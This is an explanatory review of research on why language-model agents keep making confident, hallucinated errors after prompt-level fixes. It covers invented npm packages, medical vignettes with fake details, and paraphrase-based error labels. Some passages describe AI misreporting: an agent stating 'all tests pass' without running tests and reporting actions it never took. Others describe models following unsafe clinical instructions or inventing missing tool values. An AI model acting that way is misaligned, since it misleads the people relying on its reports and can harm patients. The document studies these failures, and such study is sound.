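# Why confident errors persist in language-model agents after prompt-level fixes

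## What confident errors and prompt-level fixes are

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Language models can answer questions, write software, and carry out whole tasks for a user when developers connect them to other programs. They also produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same fluent, assured prose as true ones. The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to use only sources that exist and to say when it does not know. Such instructions can reduce the number of errors, but some remain.

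Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands, to modernize an old website using only real, published libraries. The agent writes `npx react-codeshift`, a command to fetch and run a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript code. No such package exists. The developer and the instruction are hypothetical, but the command is real. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced it to a batch of model-written instruction files that someone added to a public code repository in October 2025. By January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could, 237 repositories contained it.

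### How a model writes, and what a loop adds

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. Depending on the settings, the software either always picks the most probable token or picks one at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same question can get different answers. The software adds the token to the text, and the model computes again. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text.

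That procedure doesn't look anything up. Eriksen's explanation is that a model merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The result is plausible as text, but predicting text does not involve checking npm to see whether anyone has published a package under that name. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about packages in general: the model chooses them based on what its weights hold, without checking registry data. The confident tone also comes from prediction. A model writes "I am not sure" only if the preceding text makes those words likely enough, so a flat assertion is no sign that any checking took place.

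An agent runs a language model in a loop. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes one round. The agent starts with a goal and a "belief state", its current picture of the situation. It uses these to form a plan, then turns the plan into an action, usually a tool call. The action changes the environment. The agent then observes only part of the new situation and uses what it observes to update its memory and belief state for the next round. In many working systems, the belief state is mostly a transcript of the user's request, everything the model has written and everything the tools have returned. The model processes this transcript again at each step.

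An early false statement becomes an input to later steps. If the model writes "all tests pass" at step three without running any tests, that sentence is in the transcript at step four, next to real tool results. The later steps may be reasonable given that sentence, and the agent may merge the code and close the ticket. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, describes designs that give each sub-task its own confined context, because a shared history lets an error in one sub-task affect unrelated decisions. In the experiments of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models worked correctly for longer when the researchers removed older turns from the transcript, which also removed many of the models' own mistakes. Removing turns works only where later steps do not depend on earlier ones. An error can also affect agents outside the run that produced it. Other agents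 read react-codeshift as an instruction, and after Eriksen registered the name, he saw one to four downloads a day, which the article attributes to agents following that instruction.

The loop can also help. Normally, an install command for a missing package fails, and the error message enters the transcript and gives the model accurate information. But if somebody has registered the invented name, the command succeeds and seems to confirm the false statement.

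### The terms

Studies use these terms differently. In this report, a hallucination is model output that presents something false or unsupported as fact. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents an entity or an event, such as a package, a citation or a test run. A wrong date for a real battle is therefore a hallucination but not a fabrication. A confident error is a wrong statement worded without any doubt, whatever happens inside the model. "Try react-codeshift, though I have not checked that it exists" contains an invented name, but it is not a confident error because it warns the reader.

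Many writers include confidence in their definition of hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for cases where a model confidently generates an answer that is not true. For code, *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) counts invented libraries, functions and parameters as hallucinations, but not syntax errors, which it compares to grammatical mistakes.

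Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. It avoids the false statement but leaves the task undone. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent whose picture of a page lacks a button that is really there. If the agent reports that it is unsure how to proceed, it makes no false claim, but it also does not submit the form.

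A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about ninety of every hundred claims it holds at 90% confidence are right. That confidence may be a figure the model writes out or a probability that researchers compute from its internals, and the two can differ. A well-calibrated model can still make confident errors. For example, a model that assigns 40% to its best guess at a date, and is right 40% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But if it gives only the date each time, without stating its uncertainty, about sixty of every hundred such answers will be confident errors.

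### False by what standard

Liu and colleagues open with an example. A model is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

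They solve this by making three assumptions explicit: a reference world that determines what is true for the task, a view (the part of that world the model can see), and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Under these assumptions, each claim in an output is true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if any claim is false. Unknown claims do not count, so this definition is narrower than the one above, which includes anything unsupported that is presented as fact. In older research on summarization, a statement that the source document did not support counted as a hallucination even if it was true.

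The most important distinction here is between errors of world knowledge and unfaithfulness. In the usual version, described by Lin and colleagues, factuality errors conflict with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness errors depart from what the user supplied. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) draws a finer division, separating conflict with the user's input from conflict with the model's own earlier output. For agents, unfaithfulness must also include conflict with the results that tools return. In another example from Liu and colleagues, an agent is shown a payment page with two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and announces that it will click "Submit". If the agent had described both buttons correctly and then pressed "Cancel", Liu and colleagues would call that a planning or instruction-following error. Reports of actions that an agent never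 took are also unfaithful, because they conflict with the history of the run.

Supplying a fact can help a model that lacks it, but may achieve little when the fact was already in the transcript. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tested models in artificial environments where the researchers know every fact, found that the leading models make almost no errors about what they observe directly, but still make errors about what they observed earlier and what an action will cause.

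Liu and colleagues want their scheme to exclude cases where a model has some internal sign of uncertainty but answers confidently anyway because training or the prompt pushed it that way. They class these as incentive errors. This exclusion is hard to apply because their formal test covers only the claims in the output, and a bluff and a mistaken belief can have identical wording. Defining a confident error by its wording avoids having to distinguish the two before there is evidence about the model's internals.

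### Four kinds of remedy

Remedies differ in what they change: the prompt, the information supplied, what happens after a draft exists, or the weights.

A prompt-level fix changes the text given to the model but not its weights. It may warn that the input could contain errors, tell the model to use only real packages, or allow it to abstain. It adds no facts about the question. If the weights hold the right answer but the first wording failed to bring it out, a different wording may succeed. If they don't hold it, the best possible result is an abstention, and the model may not abstain even when asked to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and requested an answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "semantic illusion" for an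 error that an equivalent wording corrects and "confabulation" for one that recurs whatever the phrasing.

Grounding means supplying information that ties the model's answer to a web page, a document or a package registry. The common technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. Liu and colleagues argue that this works well when the model needs separate facts found in documents, but much less well when it needs the current state of a running program or of a web page the agent is changing. A model can also misread what the search returns.

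A verification step checks a draft after the model writes it. The same model, a second model or a person may review the draft, or a tool may test it, for instance by looking up each package name in the registry. These checks differ greatly in how much they depend on the abilities that failed when the model wrote the draft. A registry lookup does not depend on them at all, but it shows only that a package with that name exists, not that it is the right package or a safe one.

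Changing the weights requires further training, for example on correct package recommendations or on examples of abstention. This costs more and, as Djire and colleagues point out, ties the fix to one version of a model.

These categories overlap. Retrieved passages are part of the model's prompt, so Zheng and colleagues list retrieval, along with self-correction, among "prompting-stage" strategies. Here retrieval counts as supplying information and self-correction as a check, because the question is whether wording alone can remove an error. Some methods intervene while the model is writing, such as *PackMonitor* (2026), which keeps invalid package names out of the output. It leaves the weights unchanged and relies on an outside list of valid names, so it is closest to grounding.

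### Why published rates do not compare

We need error rates from before and after any of these remedies to judge it, but "hallucination rate" has several incompatible meanings. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate could be 30% (30 of all 100 questions), 33% (30 of the 90 it answered), or 75% (30 of the 40 it did not answer correctly).

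All three denominators are in use. OpenAI's article calculates the hallucination rate as a share of all questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) leaves abstentions out of the denominator in one of its two rates. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides by the number of questions not answered correctly, including those answered partly correctly, and *MedMemoryBench* (2026) does much the same for medical agents with a memory.

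The table adds a second invented case, in which an instruction to admit doubt makes the same model more cautious. Its last two rows use OpenAI's reported results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Case | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 33% | 75% |
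| Same model, more cautious | 45 | 15 | 40 | 15% | 25% | 27% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The invented instruction reduces hallucinations by 50%, 25% or 64%, depending on the column. It also reduces the number of correct answers by 15, which none of the three rates shows directly. The two OpenAI models differ by a factor of about three in the first and last columns, but by only 1.4 in the middle one. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" measures. Answering that requires the three underlying counts.

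Another definition, from *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), counts an answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained. In one of the paper's tests, the model should abstain on every question, so any answer is a hallucination, even a true one.

The measured rate of invented software packages also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose a model answers one request with ten package names, one of them invented, and another with a single name, also invented. Two of the eleven names are invented, or 18%. The average of the rates for the two requests (10% and 100%) is 55%, and the share of requests with at least one invented name is 100%. Djire and colleagues report the first two measures. They also found that earlier evaluations had counted modules that come with the programming language as invented, because no registry lists them. This raised the apparent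 rate for Python by as much as 9.4 percentage points.

Finally, Jackson and colleagues filtered their questions to be hard for leading models, which makes wrong answers more common than on everyday questions. They also told every model to answer only if confident and said that abstaining was better than being wrong. Their rates therefore describe the errors that remain after a prompt-level fix.

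## A warning prompt tested on clinical cases with invented details

Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested a prompt-level fix on medical chatbots in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. They added one made-up detail to each patient case and counted how often language models treated it as real, first with no guidance and then with a one-line warning.

Physicians designed the 300 cases, each containing one disease, symptom or test that does not exist. The made-up terms included "black blood cells" and "renal stormblood rebound echo", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. The researchers submitted the cases to six models. The warning was a reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. In another condition, the researchers lowered the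 temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.

According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), a response counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. A response passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or did not mention it. Passing responses that leave out the detail is generous, since a doctor who reads an answer that omits an invented test does not learn that the record contains a mistake.

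The models accepted the invented detail in 66% of cases on average without the warning and 44% with it. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model and the best of the six, went from 53% to 23%. The worst, a distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one), accepted more than 80% of the details without the warning. Lowering the temperature made no real difference. Medical Economics gives a range of 50% to 82.7% for the six models without the warning, but the lower figure does not fit with GPT-4o being the best at 53%. Klang, one of the senior authors, said errors fell by nearly half, but the average fell by a third and GPT-4o's rate by 57%.

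### Why the warning helps and why errors remain

A vignette presents the invented detail as something a clinician has already found. The user asks what it means, not whether it is real, and a model is much more likely to answer such a question with an explanation than an objection. The warning changes the text before the answer, which makes a sentence like "I do not recognize this test" more likely.

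The warning adds no medical knowledge. The model still has to pick the one invented term out of a case full of real ones, and a strange name is a poor guide because some real diseases, such as maple syrup urine disease, have strange names. Instructing the model "do not hallucinate" or stating a penalty for errors may make it more careful, but doesn't identify the false detail either.

Let *q* be the probability that the model treats the details of a case as open to question, and *r* the probability that it then picks out the false one. It accepts the invented detail with probability 1 − *qr*. The warning mainly raises *q*. Even if it raised *q* to 1, the model would still accept the invented detail with probability 1 − *r*.

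GPT-4o passed 47% of the cases without the warning and 77% with it. Since *q* cannot exceed 1, *r* must be at least 0.77. If *r* was the same in both conditions, *q* was at most 0.47/0.77, or 0.61, without the warning, so GPT-4o left the premise unexamined in at least 39% of cases. These bounds are rough because some answers passed by leaving the detail out, which may not have required recognizing it as false. The bounds also don't explain the 23% of cases that GPT-4o failed despite the warning. It may have ignored the warning in some and examined the details but missed the false one in others. Asking it directly about each term it had accepted ("Is there a test called this?") would help to tell these apart.

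Other experiments support the idea that models often fail to question a premise they are able to reject. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on false or controversial claims presented in different tones, from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". Ten of the models rejected the claims significantly less often, by up to 15%, when the tone was confident. The claims were the same in every tone, so missing knowledge cannot explain the difference.

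Giskard, the company behind that benchmark, later extended it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that these models were better than others at correcting a false claim that the user stated explicitly, but had no statistical advantage on leading questions and subtle false premises. Extra reasoning evidently helps little if the model uses none of it to check the premise.

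### Why temperature zero does not help

Before picking a token, the software raises each candidate's probability to the power of 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, the more likely tokens gain probability and the less likely ones lose it, and at zero the software takes the most likely token. *Investigating the Role of Prompting and External Tools in Hallucination Rates* (Barkley and van der Merwe, 2024) describes output at low temperature as more reliable and predictable. It is reliable in that the model gives much the same answer each time, but that answer can still be wrong.

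Suppose that at some point in its answer, the model assigns a 70% probability to a token that begins an explanation of the invented test and 30% to one that begins an objection. At a temperature of 1, it objects in 30% of runs. At 0.5 it objects in 16%, and at zero it never objects. If the objection had been more likely than the explanation, lowering the temperature to zero would have removed the error.

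Across many cases these two effects can cancel out, so the temperature setting can change individual answers a good deal while barely changing the overall rate. As a hypothetical example, suppose that at a temperature of 1, 200 vignettes each have a 90% chance of misleading the model and another 100 each have an 18% chance. The model then accepts the invented detail in 66% of cases on average. At a temperature of zero, it accepts the detail in all of the first group and none of the second, for a rate of 67%.

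Allaf and Ozcan (2026), who ran five models at temperature zero in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, warn that this setting alone does not guarantee identical output from one run to the next in practice.

Chance causes some errors, and those respond to changes in how the software picks tokens. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a 2026 paper on long answers, the researchers intervened while models were writing to reduce what they call decoding risk. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 13 to 33 percentage points. They chose the best version of the intervention for each model after seeing the results, and they describe the gain as an upper limit rather than what a usable method would deliver. This is compatible with the vignette result, because an unlucky token early in a long answer can lead to further false statements, whereas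 an invented diagnosis in the user's message is there before the model picks any tokens.

### Newer models

In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), the same group repeated the test on GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had. A single mitigation prompt cut the rate to 7.67%.

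| Model | No warning | With warning | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six earlier models | 66% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

With the warning, GPT-5's error rate was a third of GPT-4o's, but without it, GPT-5's was higher. By the algebra above, GPT-5 could pick out at least 92% of the invented details once it looked for them, but by default it treated the case as open to question at most 38% of the time. Most of its errors were therefore semantic illusions, which a change of wording corrects. The errors that remained, in 7.67% of cases, may be confabulations, but establishing that would require testing more than one alternative wording. These results also come from a single model, which is no longer a leading one.

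More recently, in May and June 2026, Allaf and Ozcan asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and again GPT-4o, 100 questions about orthodontics. Forty-five of the questions named something invented, such as a nonexistent bracket system. The models received no warning. The audit's headline figure, hallucinations in 90% of all responses, mostly reflects untraceable citations.

A narrower count is closer to the vignette test. Of the 225 responses to the 45 questions with an invented element, 98 (44%) discussed an invented appliance or device at length without hedging. An automatic rule scored the responses by looking for 36 hedging patterns, and it may have wrongly counted long, flat corrections that matched none of them. Even so, the audit gives little reason to think that the default behaviour had gone away by mid-2026. The audit did not test how much of this behaviour a warning would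 have removed.

### The cost in false alarms

A warning could also make a model doubt true information. The vignette study could not detect this because every case contained an invented detail, so a model that answered every case with "some of this information may be wrong" would have scored a perfect 0%.

Where invented details are rare, the warning could cause more false alarms than it prevents errors. If 100 of 10,000 patient notes contained an invented term, the warning would prevent 22 errors at the average rates for the six models. If it also led the model to question something genuine in one of every 50 remaining notes, it would cause 198 false alarms, nine for each error prevented. At GPT-5's rates, it would prevent 57 errors, with between three and four false alarms for each. The one-in-50 rate is an assumption. Measuring the real rate would require running a mixed set of questions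 with and without the warning, such as Allaf and Ozcan's set, which includes 55 questions with nothing invented.

Invented terms are also an unusual kind of mistake. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the vignette study as not mimicking real-world use because the researchers planted the false details. Medical Economics mentions typing errors, misheard symptoms and text copied forward from old notes as ways a false detail could get into a real prompt. Many of these would put a real condition into the record of a patient who does not have it. To catch that, a model would need evidence about the patient, not just knowledge of which diseases exist, and a general warning supplies no such evidence. The problem also extends beyond made-up words. In a later study of nine models, described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI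 Lie?*, models repeated false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes and social media discussions.

### Safety reminders and demands for brevity

Another Mount Sinai-led study, published in September 2026, tested short reminders against a different failure, obedience to unsafe instructions. The reminders encouraged 20 open-weight models to verify a request or refer it to someone else when it conflicted with safety. Harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved, according to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*. The models chose from a list of actions, which in the cases that *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* describes has two unsafe options, such as ignoring an allergy alert, and two safe ones, such as confirming the allergy. Even with safe options listed, the models still chose a harmful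 one about a tenth of the time after the reminders, so failing to spot an invented term is not the only reason errors persist after a warning. The researchers also ran each case ten times. In 80% of these groups, the model gave the same type of answer in every run, so there is little randomness for a lower temperature to remove.

Telling a model to be brief, which many developers do for reasons unrelated to accuracy, can make it more likely to accept a false claim. Le Jeune and colleagues tested this effect with questions drawn from satirical articles and other unreliable sources. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. A model answered Italy and described a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders. The researchers compared neutral instructions ("Your task is to answer questions asked by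 the user") with several that asked for a concise answer or one of a few words. Asking for brevity significantly weakened resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. They think this happens because rejecting a false claim takes some justification, and a short answer has no room for it.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports an apparently opposite result. Asking large models for brief answers raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points on 115 questions in mathematics, science, common sense and reading comprehension. But Hakim had selected these questions from a pool of 1,485 because small models did better on them than large ones under the standard prompt, so almost any new wording might have corrected some of the large models' answers. The questions also had correct answers, so a model did not need to challenge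 them. Brevity can plausibly help when a longer answer gives the model more chances to go wrong, and do harm when the model should say that the question rests on a mistake. In Hakim's set, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models on reading comprehension, which requires combining several sentences of a passage.

A request to an agent can have a false premise because it leaves something out. Le Jeune and colleagues also asked models to call software tools without giving them a piece of information that the tool required. The models tended to invent the missing value instead of withholding the call, and accuracy fell further than under any other change to the request they tried. A warning that the input may contain errors does not obviously cover this case, since nothing in the user's request is false.

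## Which wrong answers an instruction to admit doubt can change

The tests with invented medical details used a single warning, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, by Hazel Kim and colleagues, describes a test with many wordings. For most of the questions that their models never answered correctly, at least one wording led a model to admit doubt. A small share of the errors never came with any doubt, and existing detection methods missed about half of those.

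### Asking one question many ways

Kim and colleagues tested two small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on short factual questions from the public datasets TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models had no documents or search, so a right answer had to come from their weights.

When a model answered a question wrongly, the researchers looked at its answers to up to 30 paraphrases of that question, each combined with several instructions. Three of the instructions only asked for a short answer. A fourth asked for the most likely answer and added, "If uncertain, say: I don't know." They ran each combination under five decoding settings, one that always takes the most probable token and four that allow different amounts of randomness. This gives up to 450 replies per question without the fourth instruction and up to 600 with it.

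Each reply is either correct, doubtful or a committed wrong answer. In the formal definitions, a reply is doubtful if the model refuses to answer or gives its answer a confidence score of zero, so a best guess at 10% confidence still counts as committed. Let *c*₀ be the original prompt and *V* the set of variants. If the reply to *c*₀ is correct, there is no error to classify. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels:

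- Semantic illusion: the reply is correct for at least one prompt in *V*.
- Expressed uncertainty: no reply to *c*₀ or *V* is correct, and at least one is doubtful.
- Confabulation: no reply to *c*₀ or *V* is correct, and none is doubtful.

Suppose three models reply to the question "In what year did the Port Ellery lighthouse open?" and the right answer is 1874. The lighthouse, the models and their replies are invented.

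| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 1869 | 1869 | 1869 |
| "When did Port Ellery's lighthouse begin operating?" | 1874 | 1869 | 1871 |
| Same paraphrase, temperature 0.7 | 1869 | 1880 | 1869 |
| Same paraphrase, with permission to say "I don't know" | I don't know | I don't know | 1869 |
| Label without the last prompt | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Confabulation |
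| Label with the last prompt | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty | Confabulation |

All three models would have given a user who asked the original question the same wrong date, with no sign of doubt. One of Model A's replies is also "I don't know", but its label stays the same because a correct reply takes precedence over a doubtful one. Model C gives two different wrong dates, which still counts as a confabulation because the rule requires only that every reply be wrong and none doubtful.

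Other researchers use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), which shares an author with Kim's paper, defines a confabulation as a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that sometimes names the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Under Kim's rules, the wrong answer would be a semantic illusion, because the right answer also appears.

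A paraphrase could produce a right answer by containing a clue. To test for this, Kim and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer after each paraphrase with its probability after the original question. The differences centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so clues do not explain why the models could answer only the semantic illusions. The division into these two groups became fairly stable at about ten paraphrases. Further paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured confabulation rate is an upper limit on the rate of errors that no paraphrase would correct.

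Getting one reply right is an easy test to pass, however. On the median semantic illusion, Gemma was right on 17% of the variants and Llama on 13%. Some of those correct replies may be lucky guesses, since a model choosing at random among ten plausible answers has a 96% chance of picking the right one at least once in 30 independent tries. And a user who rewords a question and gets several different dates still has to find out which is right.

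### What permission to say "I don't know" changed

The researchers labelled the wrong answers twice, once using only the three short-answer instructions and once using all four. The labels below are for ten paraphrases per question.

| Instructions used for labelling | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that only ask for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
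| The same three plus one that invites "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The instruction to admit doubt changed almost nine in ten confabulations, nearly all of them into expressions of uncertainty. The models could therefore express doubt on these questions, even though their ordinary answers left it out.

The number of errors did not fall, though. Both rows classify the same wrong answers. The 30 percentage points that moved into expressed uncertainty came from questions where the original reply was a committed wrong answer, like Model B's 1869. Those replies are confident errors by this report's definition under either labelling.

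The 32% figure overstates how often a user would see the model abstain, because a single doubtful reply under any condition is enough for the label. With ten paraphrases and five decoding settings, a model has up to 50 chances to produce one under the fourth instruction. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of expressing doubt, 92% of the questions that the model never got right would get the label, while a user asking once would see doubt 5% of the time. Real replies to the same question resemble each other, so the gap between the two rates is probably smaller, but we can't calculate it from the label table.

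The share of questions labeled semantic illusions stayed steady, but it could not have fallen, because a question that has produced one correct reply keeps that label whatever the model says under a new instruction. The instruction may therefore have led the models to abstain on many of these questions or on none.

Models do make some recoverable errors with little doubt. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that models reliably answered correctly, then asked them in a different setting, such as a child requesting help with a school project. The models got some of them wrong. In between 10% and 40% of these errors, depending on the model and the measure of certainty, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. An instruction that depends on the model being unsure would probably miss many of these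 high-certainty errors, even though the model answers the plain question correctly.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports abstention rates closer to what a user would see. Moon gave 500 trivia and factual questions to 12 versions of small open models. With no rule about abstaining, the models abstained on 4% of the questions on average. Adding a line that permitted abstention raised this to 55%. That figure covers all questions, including those the models would have answered correctly.

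Newer models also lose some correct answers. *FinCutBench* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 on financial knowledge with multiple-choice questions. On 1,800 questions about January to September 2026, adding an "I don't know" option raised five models' accuracy on the questions they still answered, but lowered the share of all questions they got right. Part of that loss comes from fewer lucky guesses, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

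### Errors without doubt are harder to detect

A developer might combine such an instruction with a detector that flags suspect answers. Seven of the 14 methods that Kim and colleagues evaluated rely on uncertainty, as shown by doubtful wording, disagreement between repeated answers, or signals inside the model. The next table gives the share of wrong answers that these methods missed and the share of flagged errors that they corrected, averaged across methods.

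| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, three-instruction labels | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, four-instruction labels | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, three-instruction labels | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected, four-instruction labels | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The miss rate for confabulations rose from about a third to a half because the set of answers counted as confabulations changed, not because any detector got worse. The detectors received only the original questions, so they judged the same answers both times. Confabulations fell from 36% of the wrong answers to 4%. Given the two miss rates, the detectors must have missed about 32% of the answers that left the group, close to the 30.8% in the expressed-uncertainty column.

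Instructing a model to admit doubt removes the errors it was unsure about, and detectors are worse at finding the errors that remain. Because of this selection effect, anyone who measures a detector before adding the instruction will overestimate how well it works afterwards.

The size of the effect depends on which errors one counts. Out of 100 wrong answers, the detectors miss about 35. If an instruction removed all 32 with the expressed-uncertainty label and left the rest unchanged, the detectors would miss 25 of the remaining 68, or 37%. There would be ten fewer undetected errors, but the overall miss rate would hardly change because most of the remaining errors are semantic illusions. The miss rate would increase greatly only among the four confabulations.

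The 50.4% is also imprecise, because results varied widely across the seven methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points. Methods that use internal signals did best on confabulations, and those that rely on expressions of doubt in the wording did worst.

Several other experiments support this. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats with the same meaning in its most probable answer and in 15 random samples. They measured how often a detector rates a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, where 50% is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a method based on disagreement between samples scored 92% on errors that varied and 52% on errors that repeated. A method based on token probabilities scored 85% and 62%, respectively. Like confabulations, repeated errors lack a sign that detectors rely on, but the two are not quite the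 same, since a paraphrase might correct a repeated error.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to which models gave an average token probability of at least 95%. Five remedies that leave the weights unchanged, including a defensive prompt and asking the model to correct itself, removed at most 5% to 8% of these errors while preserving at least 97% of the correct answers. When the researchers drew ten new answers to each question, 68.4% of the errors recurred with the same invented name or fact.

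That seems to conflict with an instruction that draws out doubt on nearly nine in ten confabulations. But Huang counts only very confident errors and requires a remedy to leave almost every correct answer in place. Kim's labels require only one doubtful reply among many and do not account for correct answers lost.

Training a model to abstain can also leave confident errors in place. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) trained six small models to say "I'm not sure" on questions where their original token probabilities were low. In the paper's error breakdown, the trained models still answered 39% of all questions wrongly, and answers with probabilities too high for the method to flag accounted for 36 of those 39 percentage points. This is partly by design, since the method targets only low-confidence answers, but it shows how many confident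 errors can remain.

### Supplying the missing fact

Of the errors they flagged, the same seven methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions but only about 2% of the confabulations that remained after the fourth instruction. They corrected an even smaller share of all errors, because these percentages leave out the errors they missed.

Three other methods in the comparison bring in outside knowledge. One of them, DRAG, gives a small model evidence prepared with the help of a larger one. These three methods corrected about 20% of confabulations, far more than the others did, but they did better on semantic illusions, where the models could already produce the right answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that success depends on whether the added material contains the fact the model lacks. A search that returns three pages about Port Ellery won't correct the lighthouse's opening date if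 none of them gives it.

The three methods also flagged all the error types at similar rates, so effort goes into retrieving facts that the model might have given in response to a paraphrase. Kim's team recommends trying paraphrases first. Of the 91 papers on hallucination they audited, 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, but most of those had not checked whether a different wording would correct the error.

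### Is the result built into the definition?

Since the label already requires every tested prompt to fail, it may seem circular to report that prompt-based methods fail to correct confabulations.

Kim and colleagues reply that they used the paraphrases only to assign labels. The methods they evaluated received the original question but not the paraphrases or the labels. The gap between semantic illusions and confabulations also appeared for methods that don't paraphrase, such as those that read the model's internal state or change how it picks tokens.

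The result doesn't follow from the definitions alone, since a method could have succeeded where hundreds of prompts had failed, and some methods occasionally did. But the gap between semantic illusions and confabulations is still less surprising than it looks. An error counts as a semantic illusion only if the model gave the right answer at least once, so any method that changes the model's output has some chance of producing that answer again. With a confabulation, every attempt in the grid has already failed, so a method that adds no information is much less likely to correct it, whether or not the method uses paraphrases.

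The findings on outside knowledge and detection are better evidence that the categories reflect a real difference. A retrieved document could correct a confabulation without contradicting the definition, yet most confabulations persisted. An error that resists rewording could also still be easy to detect. Under the first set of labels, the uncertainty-based methods missed confabulations and semantic illusions at nearly the same rate. The gap appeared only after the questions that could produce doubt were removed from the confabulation group, which suggests that these detectors fail more because of the absence of doubt than the absence of a right answer.

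### Larger models and models with tools

The label percentages come from two small models and may be quite different for leading models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. By that standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet without intermediate reasoning, the same models failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts when asked about them in several phrasings and from both directions (who did a thing, and what a person did).

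Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts stored but not directly recalled. Kim's grid includes neither a leading passage, which would count as a hint, nor an instruction to reason. Some answers Kim labels as confabulations could therefore involve facts that the model has stored and could recall with more computation. In a leading model, this may be the more common case.

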